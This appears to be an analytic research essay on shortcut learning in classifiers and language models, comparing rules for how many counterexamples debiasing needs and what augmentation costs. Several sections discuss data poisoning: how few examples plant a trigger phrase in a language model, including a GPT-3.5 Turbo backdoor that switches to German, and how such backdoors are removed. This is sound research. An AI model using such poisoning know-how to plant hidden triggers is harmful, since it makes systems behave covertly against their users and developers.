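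Counterexamples can explain this result, even though it looks like the reverse of dilution. The 500 images fit both the rule "anything with a patch is a 7" and the rule "the digits 0 to 4 are 7s". The 9,000 added images contradict the second rule but not the first, so the experiment varied the number of counterexamples to a competing rule. It doesn't show that adding agreeing examples would help a network give up a shortcut.

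Clarke and colleagues found similar effects in language models, but with limits. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, needed about 500 cue examples to learn the cue, however strongly the ordinary data ruled out other explanations. When the average batch contained fewer than one cue example, more ordinary data weakened the cue again. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which replacing a quarter of the data from the cue examples' source with data from an unbiased source nearly stopped a model from picking up a trait.

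### Why some theories predict a constant number and others a constant share

To explain their results, Clarke and colleagues use a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If k is the number of cue examples and n is the number of ordinary examples of the same kind, the strength of the cue (from 0 to 1) is

1 / (1 + P/k + P/(Q + n)),

where P and Q describe how strongly the penalty discourages the model from attributing the behaviour to the cue and to the task. They use P = 1,500 and Q = 50 as an illustration. With these values, one can calculate how many cue examples it takes to reach a strength of 0.5:

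| Ordinary examples of the same kind (n) | Cue examples needed (k) |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 2,950 |
| 10,000 | 1,760 |
| 100,000 | 1,520 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 |

The number of examples needed to teach a new false cue falls towards a constant as the training set grows, so a is slightly negative and approaches 0. Much the same happens, for a similar reason, with a learner that picks the shortest description.

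*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a different explanation. Seddik and Seddik analyse a single artificial neuron and ask how strong a cue must be when it occurs in a share p of the examples of one class. If the neuron can adapt its features to the data, the required strength scales as p^(−1/4), so cutting p to a hundredth of its value requires a cue about 3 times as strong. If it can't, the required strength scales as p^(−1/2), and the same cut requires a cue 10 times as strong.

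They say this mechanism is consistent with the near-constant number of examples in language models, but I don't think it explains that result. A phrase doesn't become stronger when the training set grows, and at a fixed strength their formula requires a fixed share of the training set, which means a = 1. The mechanism does explain why a network that learns features might need only a small share. Their neuron minimises the average loss over an infinite population, so the number of examples never enters the calculation. The linear theory of Yang and colleagues also describes cue examples only as a share, for the same reason.

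### Does the result carry over to counterexamples?

A near-constant number of examples for teaching a cue makes the count rule more plausible, because it means that about a hundred examples can have a lasting effect on a network even when they are a tiny part of its training set. A strict share rule for counterexamples would need an explanation of why counterexamples behave differently from examples that teach a cue.

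A plausible explanation is that a rare cue has almost no counterexamples. If a phrase occurs only in the 250 documents that teach the cue, every document containing the phrase supports the cue, whether the training set has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. A shortcut, by contrast, has counterexamples, and their share falls as agreeing examples are added. If someone added agreeing examples to MNLI until it had ten times as many overlapping "entailment" pairs, counterexamples would drop from 11% to 1.2% of the overlapping pairs.

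So a network might respond to the share of counterexamples among examples with the shortcut and still need a nearly constant number of examples to learn a rare cue. The experiments on teaching false cues can't rule this out, because they never add ordinary examples in which the cue is present but predicts nothing.

The intended feature can also be much harder to learn than a cue such as a fixed phrase or a bright pattern, which is about as easy to extract as a feature can be. The results on phrases are therefore most relevant to counterexamples whose intended feature is easy to extract. The April 2020 experiments also showed the least dilution in those cases.

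Souly and colleagues also tried to remove a cue. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned from 90 or 180 examples to switch to German after a cue phrase, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. After 100 of these, the models switched languages less than 30% of the time when the phrase appeared. Removing most of the behaviour took about as many examples as teaching it. But these examples came after the original training, when the size of the original set matters less, and they discouraged German answers in general rather than contradicting the cue.

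The most important difference between teaching a cue and removing a shortcut may be the effect of memorisation. The cue examples all share the cue, so a network that memorises them can easily learn it in the process. But a network that memorises counterexamples one by one keeps the shortcut, as Sagawa and colleagues' large models did when trained on all the agreeing examples. If people train larger models as their datasets grow, the number of examples that teaches a cue could therefore stay the same while the number of counterexamples needed to remove a shortcut rises.

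## What does the answer imply for the cost of debiasing by augmentation?

If someone augments a training set separately for each shortcut, the cost is

number of shortcuts × counterexample budget for each × price of a counterexample.

The number of counterexamples needed per shortcut, c × Nᵃ, depends on the training-set size N. Suppose the 600 pairs that Jha added to MNLI are exactly enough to stop a model from adopting one shortcut at MNLI's size of about 393,000 pairs. If MNLI grew tenfold, preventing that shortcut would still take 600 counterexamples under the count rule, but 6,000 under the share rule and about 1,900 if a is 0.5. For 50 shortcuts that are equally hard to prevent, the totals would be 30,000, 300,000 and about 95,000.

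The share rule is less worrying if ordinary examples are expensive too. Counterexamples to 50 shortcuts would come to 7.6% of both the original training set and the larger one, so their cost would grow no faster than the cost of the ordinary examples. The rule is most worrying when ordinary examples are nearly free, for example because they come from the web, but somebody has to write the counterexamples.

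### The price of a counterexample

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews and sentence pairs to change the label while changing as little else as possible. They paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, with three workers checking each sentence pair. The study cost $10,778.14 and produced 2,440 usable reviews and 9,064 usable pairs, an average of $0.94 each. Revising a sentence took about four minutes in the pilot, so at that rate 600 revisions would take 40 hours and 300,000 would take 20,000 hours.

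Language models write such examples for far less. *UNMASK*, which edited MNLI pairs to remove a shortcut while keeping the label, reports $6.89 for generating the edits and $0.23 for checking them with a second model. That is between half a cent and two cents per accepted edit, depending on how many edits served several shortcuts at once. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports a cost of about $427 for 10,000 counterfactual pairs of charts and questions, or four cents each. Costs are of the same order of magnitude for two other kinds of data. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports $77.83 for 29,000 examples that contradict a model's existing knowledge, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports one to two cents for a pair of answers with a preference label.

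At one cent per example, the costs for the tenfold larger MNLI look like this. The last column adds three human checks at Kaushik and colleagues' rate:

| Case | Counterexamples | Crowdworkers ($0.94) | Language model ($0.01) | Language model and human checks ($0.46) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shortcut, count rule | 600 | $560 | $6 | $280 |
| One shortcut, a = 0.5 | 1,900 | $1,800 | $19 | $870 |
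| One shortcut, share rule | 6,000 | $5,600 | $60 | $2,800 |
| 50 shortcuts, count rule | 30,000 | $28,000 | $300 | $14,000 |
| 50 shortcuts, a = 0.5 | 95,000 | $89,000 | $950 | $44,000 |
| 50 shortcuts, share rule | 300,000 | $280,000 | $3,000 | $138,000 |

If nobody checks the examples, the difference in cost between the count rule and the share rule is $2,700 for 50 shortcuts, which would matter to few organisations training on four million examples. With human checks, the difference is over $120,000. So for text, the exponent now matters mainly to people who need reliable labels. It would matter more where a language model can't make the counterexamples, as with medical images from a particular hospital.

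It is hard to say how much checking is necessary. A human reviewer audited 50 of the accepted MNLI edits in *UNMASK* and found that the original label still held for 45, while the other five were borderline. In the earlier illustration of a learner that treats exceptions as label noise, raising the noise from 1% to 10% increased the number of counterexamples needed from 31 to 79. At one cent each, buying two or three times as many examples is much cheaper than checking them, provided that the errors are random. If the language model makes the same mistake repeatedly, buying more won't help.

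The *UNMASK* edits start from a pair where the shortcut and the label agree, then remove the shortcut and keep the label. This makes an intended-only example, a kind that Jha and colleagues had expected to need human writers. However, *UNMASK* kept these edits out of training, so it doesn't show how well they work as counterexamples.

### How many shortcuts are there?

The number of shortcuts, the first factor in the formula, is at least as uncertain as the budget. In MNLI, *UNMASK* found 172 distinct candidate patterns before any statistical test and kept ten for further study. Three of the ten are word overlap at different thresholds. One set of counterexamples would probably deal with all three, so multiplying by ten would overestimate the number of counterexamples needed.

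Edits that change the label can also work against many shortcuts at once. If a worker turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one and leaves the genre alone, the new review contradicts the rule "horror films get bad reviews". It also contradicts any other shortcut to the negative label whose cue is still in the text, including shortcuts nobody has thought of. A recurrent network that Kaushik and colleagues trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. In natural language inference, a model given only the hypothesis classified 69% of the original pairs correctly, because of patterns in how crowdworkers write. After training on the combined data, such a model did little better than guessing.

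This suggests that the cost can be far below the product of the three factors. But the same editing process produced the training and test reviews, so part of the improvement may come from learning how the editors write.

### Balancing the data always costs more as it grows

Changing a model's behaviour and balancing its training data are different goals, and the exponent relating the number of counterexamples needed to the size of the training set is unknown only for the first. Suppose a shortcut appears in m examples and 90% of them carry the same label. With two labels, 0.9m examples agree with the shortcut and 0.1m contradict it, so balancing them takes 0.8m additional counterexamples. If the dataset grows tenfold from the same source, m also grows tenfold, and balancing takes ten times as many additional counterexamples, even if 20 would have been enough to make the model drop the shortcut.

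McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs with full word overlap that are labeled "entailment" and 261 that are not, so balancing the labels would take 1,897 more counterexamples. BERT got every subject/object swap right, though not every passive, after training with 405 added swaps, when about 76% of the overlapping pairs were still labeled "entailment".

A weak shortcut can take far more added examples to balance than a strong one. According to *UNMASK*, 88.5% of the entailment pairs in MNLI share more than two words, and 39% of all pairs that share more than two words are entailment pairs, compared with a third of the whole dataset. If these shares hold throughout MNLI, balancing the three labels among such pairs would take roughly 50,000 additions. BERT still clearly used this shortcut, since removing it lowered the predicted probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points on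 average.

### A statistical test for imbalance

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic negative review. The paper therefore treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and calls it an artifact when it is too strong to be chance.

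To find artifacts, they compute for each word

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect without bias (0.5 for two labels). They applied the test to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset with a vocabulary of 28,000 words. With so many words, some will look biased by chance, so they used a strict threshold, which corresponds to a z of about 5.

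They also model where the bias comes from. Suppose a writer thinks of an example at random, but discards it with probability r if the word occurs with the "wrong" label. Then 1/(2 − r) of the word's occurrences have the other label. If writers discard eight out of nine such examples, this share is 90%. The share doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias but makes it easier to detect.

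Passing the test is a slightly weaker goal than exact balance. For two labels, z equals the surplus of one label over the other divided by √n, so a surplus of up to 5√n passes:

| Examples with the word (m), 90% with one label | Additions for exact balance | Additions to pass the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,340 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 77,900 |

The number of counterexamples needed to pass the test grows slightly faster than the dataset, because the test allows a smaller proportional imbalance in larger datasets. More words also fail. A word with 51% of its occurrences under one label passes until it occurs about 62,500 times, so in a dataset ten times the size, many common words with tiny biases would fail for the first time. Removing all detectable artifacts from a larger dataset therefore means correcting more shortcuts and adding more counterexamples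 for each.

It is less clear whether models use these small biases. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared the words most strongly associated with a label to those least associated with it. The most strongly associated words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did. For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset with about a hundredth as many examples, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues think dataset size is the likely reason, but the two models also had different architectures.

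On the other hand, a detectable correlation may have no effect on a model. *UNMASK* used a statistical test to select ten word patterns in each of two film-review datasets, and found enough examples to check 13 of the 20 on BERT. Removing those 13 patterns while keeping the sentiment did not significantly change BERT's predictions. Money spent on balancing them would have been wasted if the aim was to change BERT's behaviour.

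### Can balancing go too far?

A balanced dataset can still contain shortcuts made of several words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive, and will then get "not very good" wrong.

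Balancing pairs of words too would, in this example, mean adding all four reviews again with the opposite labels, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the label. Balancing would become impractical long before that, since a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough information about the label.

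They also doubt that this is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when the context doesn't settle a question. For example, they assume that somebody who receives a gift is happy. Training data that balanced happy and unhappy recipients would stop a model from learning this useful default.

The argument is convincing against balancing everything, which Gardner and colleagues' definition seems to call for. It is much weaker against adding a few hundred examples that contradict a known shortcut, which usually leaves most of the correlation in place. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation.

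Some so-called shortcuts are also relevant to the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not", whose removal should often change the prediction. Word overlap is in the second group, because replacing a shared word usually means the premise no longer implies the hypothesis. Balancing the data can't be expected to make a model ignore such features, so if that were the goal, the number of counterexamples needed would be infinite.

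Their results also show how much the number of counterexamples needed depends on the test. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, got 56.2% of the non-implied pairs in HANS right, but 93.6% of the non-implied MNLI pairs with high word overlap. If the target is 90% on those MNLI pairs, the model needs no added counterexamples. HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the improvement from augmentation on HANS comes from training on those constructions.

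### Why the next counterexample may buy little

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) sorted Kaushik and colleagues' sentence edits by type and tested whether training on one type helps with another. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original SNLI pairs and 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The test pairs contained edits of one type at a time:

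| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: numbers or quantities changed | Test: negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Short phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by about four points and lowered it on negation by 14. Training on replaced short phrases did less harm, probably because that category is broad and includes many of the other changes. These figures are averages over five runs. Some results vary by up to five points between runs, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

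Joshi and He use a linear model with several intended features to explain how augmentation can make a model worse. If the edits change only one of these features, the others stay the same while the label flips, so they look just like shortcuts and the model learns to ignore them. Under simplifying assumptions, the model does worse with augmentation than without it when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the intended signal.

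The budget therefore depends on how many kinds of counterexample are included. With the total held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the examples covered more types of edit. For the same price, 20 counterexamples of each of 30 kinds are probably better than 600 of one kind, unless only that kind matters. Too few counterexamples can also be worse than none, since small numbers increased the error in Jha and colleagues' revised experiments.

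More edits from the same process didn't keep adding variety. On MNLI, a model trained on edited SNLI data did better than one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. On a question-answering task, performance on a different dataset got worse as the number of edits grew. The advantage also depended on the model. Using edited instead of ordinary data raised BERT's MNLI score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He cite one group that found edits worthwhile for question answering only if they cost much less than ordinary examples, and another that reported about the same cost per example. These comparisons measure general accuracy on new data, so edits may still be a good way to remove one particular shortcut.

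Edits can also strengthen other shortcuts. Inserting "not" is often the easiest way to make one sentence contradict another, and hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. Models trained on the edited data scored 49.6% on a test designed to expose the negation shortcut, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. Among sentence pairs with high word overlap, the share in which the first sentence implies the second also rose. Paying for edits to counter one shortcut can therefore increase what it costs to counter another.

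To reduce this risk, Gardner and colleagues suggest that about half of the edits to any given word should change the label. Under strong independence assumptions, the edited examples are then free of single-word artifacts. In a set of yes/no questions where the label changed in 43% of the edits to a typical word, most artifacts disappeared from the edited examples. A set of film reviews where every edit changed the label showed no visible improvement.

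But this condition applies to the edited examples on their own. Always changing the label can also work if every original is edited and the model trains on both versions. With two labels, a word that is 90% positive in the originals and survives all the edits is 90% negative in the edited versions, so it is balanced overall. MNLI has three labels, so each pair would need two edits, one for each of the other labels. That makes about 785,000 edits, which would cost about $740,000 at crowdworkers' rates or $7,900 at one cent each. The price doesn't depend on the number of shortcuts, but it grows in proportion to N, and the method does nothing about artifacts that the editors introduce.

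### Making the shortcut harder to learn

Augmentation can work without adding counterexamples. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) treats it as a way of changing how much each feature contributes to the network's updates. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network may learn the grass texture and memorise the few cows in deserts. Blurring the images removes much of that texture but leaves the cow's shape, which becomes relatively easier to learn. In terms of extractability, blurring lowers c.

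In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with an added shortcut, randomly moving the shortcut by up to two pixels in each epoch, while leaving the other pixels alone, significantly improved accuracy on test images, although the shortcut still predicted the label just as well. This method needs no new labels and adds almost no computation per example, whatever the size of the training set. But it requires knowing what the shortcut is and how to disturb it without damaging the intended feature, which is much easier for a patch in an image than for word overlap.

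They also analyse a network trained on several useful features, some of them rare. Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and memorises the examples that have only a rare one. If augmentation turns each feature into all the others, so that every feature is equally common, the network learns them all. The proof covers a two-layer network with far more input dimensions than training examples and a fixed training time. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, an augmented image was almost as useful as a new one once half of the independent images were available. This suggests that transforming existing counterexamples may help, though the test measured ordinary learning, not the removal of a shortcut.

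### Getting more out of existing counterexamples

Reweighting and duplication cost nothing per example. If 600 counterexamples are given half of the total weight in a dataset of 393,000, each counts about 650 times as much as an agreeing example. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is then about four times the number of counterexamples, or 2,400. It stays at about 2,400 if the dataset grows tenfold but the number of counterexamples and their share of the weight don't change. Reweighting can therefore make up for the falling share of counterexamples, but it can't add the variety that more counterexamples would provide.

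New counterexamples don't have this limit, because an editor can make one from any ordinary example. Feder and colleagues (2023) argue that counterfactual augmentation has favourable sample complexity, meaning that it needs relatively few examples to reach a given accuracy.

Copying the 600 counterexamples ten times in the larger dataset would restore their original share of 0.15%. If the network needed 6,000 only because it saw too few counterexamples during a fixed number of updates, the copies should be enough. If it needed 6,000 because it had memorised the 600, copies would do little after long training, as Puli and colleagues' theory implies. Discarding agreeing examples would then be a better option that also needs no new examples. Copies also repeat any flaws in the originals, such as the giveaway negations in about half of MNLI's 261 counterexamples to word overlap.

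Another cheap method is to retrain only the network's last layer on a small balanced set and leave the rest as it is. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in 2022. It relies on the idea that a network which uses a shortcut may still represent the intended feature, so that only the final weighting is wrong. *UNMASK* compares it with ordinary training on CivilComments, using word patterns instead of human labels to build the balanced groups:

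| Method | Worst-group accuracy, BERT | Worst-group accuracy, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network retrained on the balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%, and the large gain required no new examples.

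The same method failed on MNLI. Retraining BERT's last layer lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by 3.4 points without making it more robust, and retraining RoBERTa's changed little. *UNMASK* attributes this to the syntactic patterns being spread across all three labels, so that a new last layer can't separate them. In CivilComments, the network presumably already represents whether a comment is insulting separately from which group it mentions. If a network hasn't learned such a separate representation of the intended feature, retraining the last layer isn't enough, and the network has to learn the feature from counterexamples or more pretraining.
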